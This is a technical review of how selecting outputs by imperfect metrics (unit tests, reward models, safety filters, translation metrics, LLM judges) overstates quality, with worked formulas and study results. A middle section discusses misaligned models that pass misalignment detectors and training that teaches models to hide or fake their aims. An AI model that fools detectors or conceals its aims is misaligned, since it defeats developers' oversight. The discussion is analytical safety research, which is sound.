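A common way to generate code is to sample programs from a model until one passes a set of unit tests, which check the program's output for particular inputs. The tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass. Such a false positive corresponds to a translation that a metric overrates.

Suppose that each program a model writes for some problem is correct with probability c, and wrong but able to pass the tests with probability f. If we sample until a program passes, the one we accept is correct with probability

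c / (c + f)

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. With c = 0.01 and f = 0.04, the model will eventually produce a program that passes, but that program has only a 20% chance of being correct, however many samples we draw.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems that also have extended versions with many more tests. They had models of different strengths write at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem, accepted those that passed the original tests, and ran the extended tests on the accepted programs.

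Weaker models produced more false positives. For some of them, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single, unselected program from GPT-4o, so unlimited sampling could not bring them up to GPT-4o's level. Anyone who used the original tests both to select and to evaluate programs would have missed this, because a weak model with enough attempts would seem to solve nearly everything. Comparing a reranked translation system with a stronger system that uses greedy decoding is the same mistake.

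More sampling can also do harm if a wrong program is worse than no program. A model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where false positives are more common. In the table's example, half of the problems are easy (c = 0.6, f = 0.01) and half are hard (c = 0.01, f = 0.04). A correct program is worth 1, and the last two columns subtract either 1 or 4 for each false positive.

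| Attempts allowed | Correct | False positive | Net value, cost 1 | Net value, cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 3% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 43% | 5% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 50% | 8% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 53% | 17% | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| 100 | 59% | 41% | 0.19 | −1.03 |

The share of correct programs keeps rising with more attempts, so if mistakes carry no penalty, the developers should keep sampling. With a penalty of 1 per mistake, four attempts are best, and with a penalty of 4, two are. The tests don't become less accurate at separating correct programs from incorrect ones on any single problem, unlike a reward model that overrates rare responses. The change in which problems remain unsolved is enough to produce a peak.

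Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With smaller penalties, the results varied more. Extra attempts made false positives much more common for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually more common for the Code Llama models, which could therefore use many more attempts. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

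Other details limit how far these numbers apply. Most of the effect came from coding problems with poor tests, and the models and benchmarks are now old. The method also took the first program that passed, and ranking programs by several signals might avoid some false positives. These details affect c and f but not the formula, so the ceiling could be much higher for a current model with good tests.

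### Whether more tests help

The obvious remedy is to write more tests. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) found that extra tests caught more wrong programs, but the gains diminished after the first doubling. The method used to generate the tests mattered more than their number, and methods with access to a correct solution still performed better when every method produced five times as many tests.

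*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports more encouraging results for small test sets. Two small Qwen models wrote programs for problems from programming contests, and random subsets of the tests let through similar shares of wrong programs. Wrong programs tended to fail many tests, so one test was about as useful as another. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, because any test can easily reject a program that fails on many inputs, and the false positives that remain fail only on inputs nobody tested. Stroebl and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

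Everyday programming tasks often have no test suite, so developers have a model write the tests as well as the code. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes N programs, writes M tests with each program in view, and keeps the program that passes the most of the N × M tests. The method helps only if the tests are sound, meaning their expected answers are right, and can distinguish good programs from bad ones. A program can pass an unsound test by making the same mistake as the test.

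*Verification Trap* (2026) examined what happens when the model that writes the tests starts from a false premise about the task. It measured how often selection from 64 candidate programs per problem went wrong even though a better choice was available. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 did not change this error rate on the extended version of HumanEval and lowered it by only 2.6 points on MBPP.

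Thirty tests from the same misinformed writer all have the same error. They add votes for the wrong program but no independent evidence, much like the fresh data in the straight-line example by Bastani and colleagues.

### A safety filter followed by a reward model

In code selection, a false positive goes straight to the user. In the chatbots that Wachi and colleagues studied, a reward model then chooses among the responses that the safety filter accepted, which can make the filter's mistakes more or less likely to reach the user.

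In the paper's simplest example, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The safe responses have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors are five times as large on the unsafe ones. With one candidate, the accepted response is unsafe 2.3% of the time. Choosing the accepted response with the highest predicted reward from 8,192 candidates gives an unsafe one almost every time and lowers the average true reward from 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random from the accepted responses would have kept the unsafe share near 2.3%.

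Wachi and colleagues found a smaller effect with real models. They drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 test prompts from collections meant to provoke harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier labelled the chosen responses as safe or unsafe. The unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one candidate per prompt to 13.4% with 256.

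An unsafe response can be selected either because no safe response passed the filter or because the reward model scored it above all the safe ones. The first case became less common as the pool grew, since a larger pool is more likely to contain at least one safe response. The second became more common and accounted for the whole increase in unsafe selections.

Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, reversed the result. The candidates, the filter and the safety labels stayed the same, but the share of chosen responses that were unsafe fell to 6.8% with 256 candidates. At that pool size, no candidate was safe in 1.6% of cases under both models. An unsafe response outscored the safe ones in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

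Whether more search reduces safety therefore depends on which accepted responses the reward model scores highest, and checking the filter's average accuracy would not reveal this. With Beaver, the filter's own mistakes were still the larger part of the problem, because 9.1% of responses were unsafe even without selection by the reward model. These percentages also depend on the final safety classifier. If it misses some of the same kinds of unsafe responses as Llama Guard, the true unsafe shares could be higher.

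### Sampling error and metric error in model selection

A developer who trains several models and keeps the one that scores highest faces the same problem on a larger scale, because that one choice affects every future output. Two kinds of error can make the chosen model look better than it is. Sampling error comes from using a limited number of test questions, some of which happen to suit one model. Metric error comes from flaws in grading, such as accepting confident but wrong answers.

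New test questions remove the first kind of error but not the second. Suppose a company trains 20 variants of a model, all of which would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. It tests them on 1,000 questions and keeps the best. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points. The table compares this case with a grader that is right on average but whose errors vary between the variants by the same amount. The scores in the table are the chosen variant's average, treating the variants' errors as independent.

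| Source of error | First test | New questions, same grader | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few questions | 72.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Grader | 72.7% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Both | 73.8% | 71.9% | 70.0% |

In the second row, the new test again shows a lead that doesn't exist, and it would do so even with a million questions. The last row is more realistic and in a way more misleading, because the score falls on the new questions. A careful team might assume that this fall corrects the whole error, although it removes only half.

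Public leaderboards can have both problems. If a company privately tries 20 equally good variants on a leaderboard and publishes only the top score, that score will average 2.7 points more than the score of an equally good rival that submits one model. Variants of one model usually fail many of the same questions, so the real advantage would be smaller. Retesting the published model on new questions would remove the part of the advantage due to chance. If the leaderboard uses an LLM judge, finding the rest requires careful human assessment or a different grader whose errors aren't related to the judge's.

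### Picking a model with a misalignment detector

The choice among models has higher stakes when developers are selecting for safety. A misaligned model, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, might behave well in tests. Suppose developers have a detector that catches some misaligned models. They could train a model to pass the detector, or they could use it only to reject models after training.

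A 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that rejecting models is much safer. In its example, developers have a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

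Training against the detector probably leaves the chance that a model is aligned at 10%. The post assumes that any misaligned model that fails is very similar to one that passes, so a small change during training is enough to fool the detector, and every model passes. If developers instead discard the models that fail and train again from a random idea, the chance that a passing model is aligned works out to 50%.

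This is the same formula as for sampling code until it passes, with aligned models in place of correct programs. Here too, making more attempts doesn't lower the accepted model's chance of being aligned, though the formula has the same weakness if the attempts are not independent.

One commenter on the post pointed out that alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose we change the example so that it is equally likely that 19% of ideas work or that only 1% do. The average is still 10%, and if the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But a model that passes after ten failures has only a 25% chance of being aligned, and one that passes after 20 failures has a 12% chance. Each failure makes the hard case more likely, and in that case most models that pass are false positives. A developer who keeps going until a model passes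 ends up with an aligned one 38% of the time.

The 38% is much better than 10%, so correlated ideas weaken the argument but don't defeat it. The quality of the detector matters more. The post concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Combining detectors could help. In the original example, two detectors of the same quality with unrelated errors would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. But unrelated errors are as hard to guarantee here as they are for translation metrics.

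The number of models also matters when developers look for the highest score instead of any pass. If one training run in 100 produces a misaligned model that gets the detector's top score, a team choosing among five models has a 5% chance of encountering one, while a team choosing among 500 has a 99% chance. Real teams also use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which makes their search less random. The post acknowledges this but argues that overfitting by validation is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting by training.

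Experience with translation metrics fits that reply. The hotel review that BLEURT overrated came from training on the metric, not from reranking. But choosing the best of 1,000 samples with COMET-QE also gave bad translations, so selection is safe only while the search is too weak to find outputs that the metric wrongly scores highly. Choosing among five complete training runs is a weak search, but running hundreds of automated experiments scored by the same detector might not be.

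A reply to the post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects the idea that developers should always keep a detector out of training. It writes the argument in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the detector usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may raise the prior odds that a model is aligned. In the original example, the prior odds are 1/9 and the ratio is 9, so a model that passes the test has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training made the detector useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, that chance would be 60%. If training only taught the models to hide their aims, it would be 10% or lower. The outcome depends partly on timing. The reply suggests that guiding a weak model early might shape its aims before it can fake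 them.

In the example, only 18% of models pass, so developers would need 5.6 training runs on average to get one that passes. If each run cost $10 billion, as in the reply's scenario, few developers would keep discarding models, and a team that expects to use its first or second model gains little from a strict test. The reply recommends using failures to learn which training ideas are bad instead of drawing again at random. This is sensible, but it makes the search less like independent sampling and gives the detector's errors more influence over what the developers build next.

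Both posts treat the detector's error rates as known, but *Misalignment classifiers* explains why they are hard to measure. Whether a wrong answer is a deception or an honest mistake depends on what the model knew and intended, so two models can produce the same transcript when only one of them is misaligned. Translation researchers can ask annotators to mark the errors in a sentence, but people reading a model's transcripts may not be able to label them correctly. Without correct labels, developers can't tell whether the figure to put into the formula is 10% or 50%.

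## Ways to rerank that depend less on one metric's errors

Reranking with several metrics is more useful than reranking with one if the metrics overrate different candidates. A candidate that one metric overrates may get an ordinary score from another, so a reranker that uses both is less likely to pick it. Developers can also replace the metric with a vote over direct comparisons between candidates, or keep the metric and trust its highest scores less.

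### Averaging ranks

Kovacs and colleagues combined metrics on the same Gemini translations for which single metrics had failed to beat greedy decoding. The metrics use different scales, so they averaged ranks instead of scores. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates for a sentence from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the candidate with the lowest average rank is chosen. Metrics that need a reference compare each candidate with the others, as in ordinary MBR.

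Averaging ranks instead of scores also limits the effect of one very large error. In the earlier example, a rare bad candidate had a true quality of −3, but the metric scored it 10. Suppose a second metric without this fault scores it about −3. Its average score is then 3.5, while the best ordinary candidate in a pool of 128 averages about 3.2, so the bad candidate is usually still chosen. With ranks, its positions of 0 and about 125 average just over 60, so it loses to any candidate that both metrics rate fairly well.

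The drawback is the amount of computation. Full MBR over 128 candidates takes 16,384 comparisons for each reference-based metric, and the ensemble that did best in the human evaluation contains eight such metrics for a language pair like English to German. Four of them only count words or characters and are fast, but the other four are much slower.

The two-step scheme described earlier, which uses QE metrics to shortlist candidates for MBR, takes less computation. With a shortlist of 32 candidates that also serve as each other's references, MBR needs 1,024 comparisons per metric. A version with one QE metric and four reference-based ones would take 4,096 comparisons and 128 QE scores, about a quarter of the work of full MBR with a single metric. But the second step can't recover a good translation that the QE filter has discarded.

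### How people rated the ensembles

The best system in the human evaluation was an ensemble that Kovacs and colleagues call rankAvg:noNC. It averages the ranks from all the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT, chrF and BLEU. Its translations had significantly fewer errors overall than those from greedy decoding (p < 0.001), and it came first in every language pair except English to Hindi, five of the six. That difference would still be significant after correcting for the number of systems compared, at least eight automatic ones per language pair, though the top system may have been a little lucky.

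The results by type of text were less uniform. The table gives MQM error scores, where lower is better.

| Text | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | rankAvg:noNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| English to German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English to German, social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
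| Chinese to English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

The ensemble beat greedy decoding on everything except news, where it did slightly worse in both directions. Each result uses only part of the 400 segments per language pair, so the news result may be due to chance.

The ensemble can prevent serious translation errors, as it did for a Chinese sentence in which an online seller says that an order hasn't gone out yet and can ship only in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX and MBR with xCOMET both chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, and the human rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. COMET-22 and CometKiwi scored that translation lower, and the ensemble picked one without the mistake. The ensemble's choice got 2 penalty points for fluency, compared with 1 for the greedy translation, so it didn't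 improve on greedy decoding in this case.

Using two metrics from the same family gives less protection against one metric's errors. Filtering the candidates with MetricX-QE and then choosing among them with MetricX gave an error score of 2.76 for Chinese manuals, higher than with MetricX alone.

### Which errors averaging removes

In the normal model, suppose we average the scores of two metrics whose errors have the same standard deviation s_E and a correlation of r. The variance of the averaged error is

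s_E² × (1 + r) / 2

Averaging two metrics halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but removes only a tenth of it if the errors have a correlation of r = 0.8. The table uses s_Q = s_E = 1 and 128 candidates, as before.

| Selection by | Apparent gain | True gain | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric | 3.67 | 1.83 | 50% |
| Two metrics, r = 0.8 | 3.58 | 1.88 | 53% |
| Two metrics, r = 0 | 3.18 | 2.12 | 67% |

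The apparent gain is the gain in the averaged score. When the metrics' errors are unrelated, adding the second metric lowers the apparent gain and raises the true gain. With r = 0.8, the second metric makes almost no difference, and adding more metrics of the same kind barely helps. The variance of their averaged error cannot fall below r × s_E², so even an unlimited number of them would give a true gain of only 1.93, which is less than two metrics with unrelated errors give.

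This may be why an ensemble with lexical metrics did so well. BLEU and chrF are poor judges of a paraphrase, but their mistakes have little to do with those of a neural network. Kovacs and colleagues also estimated how closely various combinations would agree with human scores. For Chinese to English, xCOMET-XL used for MBR had a Kendall correlation of 0.336 with the human scores. Averaging it with xCOMET-XXL and COMET-22, which are close relatives, raised this to just 0.348. (They calculated these figures on translations that rerankers had already selected, which makes them a rough guide.)

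*In the Blind* found no benefit from combining three learned QE metrics. On 25,824 human-rated translations from WMT25, MetricX-24 alone ranked systems with an average Kendall correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.26 for a weighted combination with CometKiwi and xCOMET. The other two metrics were less accurate and belong to the same family, so adding them introduced more error than it corrected.

The wrong-language translations mentioned earlier come from the same paper, and they show that combining metrics doesn't correct a fault they all share. Seven models produced up to 26 versions of each of 3,277 documents, and the researchers picked one version of each by averaging the ranks from MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL. A language identifier flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in which the identifier mistook Indonesian for Malay, but most of the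 rest were real. Of 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

A vote among the top three candidates, using COMET to measure similarity, cut the number of Russian outputs from 154 to 87. It couldn't remove them all because two Russian candidates raise each other's scores, just as two candidates with a shared mistake do in ordinary MBR. A penalty based on a language identifier brought the count to zero and made the average MetricX error only 0.05 worse. The identifier doesn't measure translation quality, but it also doesn't favor fluent Russian when the target is Kazakh, so a narrow check like this can be more useful than another general metric.

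The final selector still relied mainly on MetricX, which had rated TranslateGemma, a smaller open model, above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini. When human raters later scored the output on the 100-point ESA scale, the translations the selector had kept from smaller open models were 14 to 17 points behind the strongest WMT26 systems on the same segments, while those from GPT-5.5 or Gemini were within about two points. The raters didn't score the version that averaged ranks, so it is unclear whether an ensemble would have avoided this weakness.

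### Voting by an LLM judge

The Amsterdam system at WMT26 chose its output with a Gemini judge instead of a conventional metric. Two models each wrote eight successive versions of a translation, and the judge compared the versions in pairs. Wu and colleagues trace this pairwise method to Ramon Llull, who wrote about elections in the thirteenth century.

Let S(i, j) be the verdict when the judge sees candidate i first and candidate j second. It is 1 if i wins, −1 if j wins and 0 for a tie. Each candidate's score is

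score(i) = Σ S(i, j) − Σ S(j, i), summing over all other candidates j

In a group of eight, each candidate takes part in 14 comparisons, so scores run from −14 to 14. Showing every pair in both orders cancels position bias. If the judge always prefers the candidate shown first, S(i, j) and S(j, i) are both 1, and the pair adds nothing to either candidate's score.

The weaker judges leave many comparisons undecided this way. In the researchers' test on Chinese translations from WMT25, reversing the order changed the preferred candidate for 13.5% of pairs with Gemini-3.5-Flash and 51.4% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. These figures are close to the two judges' tie rates, so most ties probably came from contradictory verdicts that cancelled out. Surprisingly, leaving more pairs undecided hardly affected the final choice. Gemini-2.5-Flash found the best of eight Chinese translations 20.7% of the time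 and Gemini-3.5-Flash 20.2%, a difference of one text. For Russian, Gemini-3.5-Flash did somewhat better, at 36.0% against 32.5%.

Voting also reduces the effect of odd verdicts on particular pairs, because each candidate is compared with seven others. It does not correct a preference that applies in every comparison. If the judge favors elaborate wording, the most elaborate candidate has an advantage over all seven others, whichever is shown first.

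The test used eight translations from eight different systems, whereas the team's WMT26 submission used the method to choose among successive revisions by one model. Those revisions are probably more alike and therefore harder to rank. Each one also starts from the previous version, so a misunderstanding in the first draft may survive in all eight, in which case voting cannot remove it.

### When the judge is also a translator

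In the final round, Gemini-3.5-Flash judges its own translation against one from GPT-5.4. LLM judges tend to favour their own model family, which could affect the result. Wu and colleagues did not test for this, and their WMT25 results can't rule it out.

The final round can also favour a finalist that faced weak candidates in its own group, because its score from that group counts towards the result. To save computation, the judge compares each finalist with all eight candidates from the other model, which brings the total to 142 calls instead of the 240 that a full tournament of 16 would need. Suppose the Gemini finalist scored 14 in its group and 2 against the GPT candidates, while the GPT finalist scored 4 in its group and 6 against the Gemini candidates. Gemini wins by 16 to 10, although the GPT finalist did better against the other model's translations.

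A judge from a third company would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. It might still share some preferences with one of the translators, because developers train language models on much of the same text.

The Amsterdam system did well in WMT26's human evaluation, but the scores don't show how much the voting contributed. *In the Blind* calculates from those scores that the system was one of the six strongest participants, about level with GPT-5.5 and roughly two points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither of those models wrote any of the system's candidates. To isolate the effect of voting, annotators would have to compare the chosen translations with another choice from the same pools, such as each model's last revision.

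An LLM judge rated the Amsterdam system more favourably than human evaluators did. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to mark errors of accuracy, fluency and consistency. Across 21 language pairs, the Amsterdam system had an average rank of 5.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 10.5, which reverses the human order. We would expect this if LLM judges share preferences and one of them had selected the Amsterdam translations. But the human and LLM comparisons cover different language pairs and segments. GPT-4.1-mini also ranked GPT-5.5 slightly above the Amsterdam system, at 4.6, so it may just favour writing by GPT models, which supplied half of the Amsterdam candidates.

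### Choosing how hard to select

A developer with only one metric can still reduce the effect of its errors by selecting less strongly. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the point where true quality stops rising as selection gets stronger. It relies on their theorem that quality has at most one turning point, and that theorem requires the extra condition discussed earlier.

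The procedure starts with a sample of outputs that have both a metric score and a true quality score. It converts the metric scores to percentiles u and estimates r(u), the average true quality at each percentile. For best-of-n, the best pool size is the n at which

∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, from u = 0 to 1

The equation gives the pool size at which one more candidate would bring no gain on average. The developer solves it once and uses that pool size for new inputs.

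For example, let r(u) = u − 0.8u⁹⁹. True quality rises with the metric score up to about the 96th percentile and then drops sharply. The average quality of the chosen output works out to

n/(n + 1) − 0.8n/(n + 99)

which is 0.49 for one candidate, 0.84 for 11, 0.54 for 128 and 0.27 for 1,000. The best pool size is therefore 11.

The true scores are hard to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using an LLM judge or a reward model that is too expensive to run on every candidate. The procedure then stops where the judge's scores start to fall, and it misses any fault the judge shares with the metric. Human ratings would be safer, but a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about eight from the top 1/128 by metric score, where the winner of a 128-candidate pool usually lies. A team that wants to tune large pools would do better to have people rate extra outputs from the top of the range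 and weight those ratings to correct for the oversampling.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0, all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, then λ = 5 gives them chances of 57%, 35% and 8%. With λ = 20, the first candidate's chance rises to 88%.

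Khalaf and colleagues tested this in the experiments described earlier. When the metric misjudged only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates. With the trained proxies, tuning found the peak where there was one. Where any selection made the responses worse, it set λ to zero, which means no reranking. In both experiments, a formula or another model supplied plenty of true scores, and neither experiment involved translation.

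### Stopping when the score settles

Chen and colleagues developed QUIT, a method for stopping early without any true scores. It generates eight candidates at a time, tracks the best reranking score so far, and stops once that score has changed by no more than 0.001 over a set number of batches. They designed QUIT to save time, but the results also bear on metric bias. The table compares best-of-512 using CometKiwi with the fastest version of QUIT in the paper's main results, which can stop after 32 candidates. On GEMBA, an LLM judge, scores closer to zero are better.

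| Model | CometKiwi, 512 → QUIT | chrF++, 512 → QUIT | GEMBA, 512 → QUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.822 → 0.807 | 39.6 → 40.7 | −7.91 → −8.10 |
| TranslateGemma | 0.838 → 0.830 | 43.6 → 44.6 | −3.12 → −2.98 |
| Hy-MT2 | 0.837 → 0.829 | 47.7 → 48.8 | −2.37 → −2.03 |

Stopping early lowered scores on the selection metric but raised chrF++ for all three models. The LLM judge preferred the early-stopped translations for the two specialised translation models, but not for Qwen3, whose xCOMET and MetricX scores also got worse. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the later candidates partly exploited CometKiwi's errors. chrF++ scores tend to be lower for translations chosen by learned metrics, and nobody rated these translations by hand.

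However, QUIT does not guard against a decline in quality. It stops adding candidates when the metric's score levels off, so if new candidates keep including outputs that the metric overrates, the score keeps rising and QUIT keeps adding more.

### Penalties and cautious scoring

Another approach subtracts a penalty for moving away from what the base model would normally write. A common version maximises

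average metric score − KL / λ

where KL is the divergence used earlier to measure the strength of selection. The ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. No one can calculate this over every possible output, but soft best-of-n approximates it. So does another method from Khalaf and colleagues, best-of-Poisson, which runs ordinary best-of-n with a random number of candidates. For percentile scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the ideal solution's at the same average score.

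Choosing a smaller pool or a lower λ therefore already applies a KL penalty. The penalty limits how far selection can go, but it does not identify which outputs the metric has overrated. Kwa and colleagues have shown that in preference training, such a penalty can fail to keep quality from collapsing when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed.

Reranking can also penalize candidates on which the metrics disagree. One rule that Kovacs and colleagues tried scores each candidate only by its worst rank. Suppose three metrics rank one candidate 0, 2 and 40, and another 15, 20 and 18. The first has the better average (14 against 17.7), but the rule prefers the second because its worst rank is better (20 against 40). This helps if the third metric ranked the first candidate low because of a wrong name, but if that metric is unreliable for the language, the rule can reject the best translation. Human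 raters saw only the averaging versions of the one-step ensembles, so there is no comparable evidence for the worst-rank rule.

### The metrics left for evaluation

A better reranker doesn't make its own scores more trustworthy. The table shows scores averaged over all 14 language pairs in Kovacs and colleagues' study.

| Evaluation metric | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | rankAvg:noNC |
|---|---|---|---|
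| MetricX error (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 | 1.09 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 | 57.4 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 | 25.7 |

People preferred the ensemble's translations, but MetricX rated those selected using MetricX much better. COMET-22 and chrF also rated the ensemble's translations better, although the ensemble had used both metrics to choose them. xCOMET-XXL, the only metric in the table that neither reranker used, rated the MetricX selections slightly better.

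A larger ensemble leaves fewer metrics for an independent check. One version in the study used every available metric, which left none. An LLM judge that votes on the candidates is no longer a neutral judge of the result, and a team that tunes the pool size on human ratings can't also use those ratings as its final test.

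## Ways to compare systems fairly after reranking

The usual advice is to evaluate with a different metric from the one used for reranking. This corrects the bias only if the two metrics make unrelated errors. A second metric can still expose a gross fault, as chrF++ did when reranking with CometKiwi selected Chinese text for Icelandic readers. But when both metrics overrate the same candidates, a team usually can't detect the problem from automatic scores alone.

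In the Gemini experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, best-of-128 with MetricX-QE failed and an ensemble succeeded, but the two looked similar on a held-out metric. The ensemble averaged ranks from several learned metrics but used neither xCOMET nor any lexical metric.

| Evaluation metric | Greedy | Best of 128 with MetricX-QE | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX error (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
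| xCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 | 56.1 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 17.6 | 24.0 |

Reranking with MetricX-QE and reranking with the ensemble both raised xCOMET, a held-out learned metric that neither had used, but human raters judged the MetricX-QE selections to be worse than greedy decoding overall. In the breakdown by type of text, which covers German and Chinese, the raters gave the MetricX-QE selections more error points than greedy decoding on five of seven types, and gave the ensemble's selections fewer on six.

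The direction of change in the lexical metrics didn't help either, because they fell for both sets of selections. However, chrF fell by 7.9 points for the selections people disliked and by 1.1 for the ones they liked. The size of the drop may therefore be informative, but there is no safe threshold, because Freitag and colleagues saw BLEU fall by almost nine points in an experiment where the translations had improved.

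### Comparing three gains

A practical check is to compare the gain over greedy decoding on the selection metric, a related metric and an unrelated one. The team also needs to know how much an ordinary improvement changes the same three metrics. The table shows an example from Pombal and colleagues' comparison of two sizes of Tower, with score changes relative to the 7-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding.

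| Change | COMET (selection metric) | BLEURT (related) | chrF (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, greedy, English to Chinese | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.43 |
| MBR with COMET, English to Chinese | +1.16 | −0.34 | −3.48 |
| MBR with COMET, English to German | +1.31 | +0.99 | −1.25 |

The larger model moved all three metrics in the same direction. MBR produced a COMET gain over ten times as large, but chrF fell. For German, a team that checked only BLEURT would have thought the gain was confirmed. The larger model is only a rough guide because its improvement was so small, and a clearer ordinary improvement would make a better comparison.

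Score correlations don't identify which metrics share errors, so it is better to choose the unrelated metric by looking at how each one was built and trained. On individual Chinese translations, COMET's scores correlated more strongly with chrF's (0.67) than with CometKiwi's (0.56), although CometKiwi is from the same family as COMET. This is probably because COMET and chrF both compare the translation with a human reference and CometKiwi doesn't.

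Lexical metrics also tend to underrate text chosen by a learned metric. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, BLEU and chrF++ never scored a smaller Qwen model with reranking above a larger one, although human raters sometimes did. If chrF played no part in the selection and rises along with the selection metric, the improvement is therefore probably real. If chrF falls, quality may still have improved, and the team needs human ratings to find out.

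### MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a correction, which they call MintAdjust. It estimates the score that the selection metric would have given a translation if nobody had used that metric to choose it. In their main test, with COMET as the selection metric, it works as follows:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET for selection, such as the same model with greedy decoding.
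2. Score each of these translations with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET-XL and MetricX-XL.
3. Train a random forest to predict a translation's COMET score from its other four scores. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts translations by simple rules such as "MetricX error below 2". This one has 1,000 trees, each at most four levels deep.
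4. Score the translations of every system in the comparison with the four other metrics, have the forest predict their COMET scores, and average the predictions in place of the real scores.

Suppose greedy translations with a certain combination of chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores average 84 on COMET, and a reranked translation with the same combination scores 89. The forest predicts about 84 for the reranked translation, so the extra 5 points count as inflation.

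The method is convenient because it needs no human ratings, but this also limits it, since the forest is trained to predict COMET scores rather than translation quality. If a reranked translation is better in a way that only COMET measures, the correction removes the deserved increase in its score along with the bias. If the other metrics also overrate the translation, the forest's prediction is inflated too, because their scores are its inputs. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and hope that using several metrics will reduce it.

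In the normal model, imitating the selection metric can make the problem worse, because it gives the most weight to the metrics most likely to share that metric's errors. Suppose the correction uses two other metrics, A and B, both as accurate as the selection metric. A's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the selection metric's errors, and B's errors are unrelated to either. The best linear prediction of the selection metric then gives A a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of only 1/6. In the earlier comparison, the reranked system had a true quality of 1.83 and the greedy one 2.2, but their corrected scores are 2.14 and 1.83, so the worse system still scores higher. A plain average of A and B also gets the order wrong, but by much less (2.29 against 2.20).

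This doesn't settle how MintAdjust behaves in practice, because it uses a forest rather than a linear formula, and real metrics differ in accuracy. When Pombal and colleagues built MintAdjust from only lexical metrics, which share the fewest faults with COMET, it did much worse than with learned metrics.

### How well the correction worked on WMT24

The test used human scores from the 2024 WMT contest for 11 language pairs. The reranked system was Tower, which had used COMET for MBR. Pombal and colleagues measured each method by its soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confident people and the metric are about the order of two systems. For each pair, it takes the p-value from the human scores and the p-value from the metric, and subtracts the difference between them from 1:

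soft pairwise accuracy = average of 1 − |p_human − p_metric|, over pairs of systems

A pair contributes nearly 0 if the human scores show with near certainty that Tower is worse than the other system and the metric shows with near certainty that it is better. It contributes 1 if the human scores and the metric support the same order with equal certainty. Only pairs that included Tower counted, and the last column of the table covers only those with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

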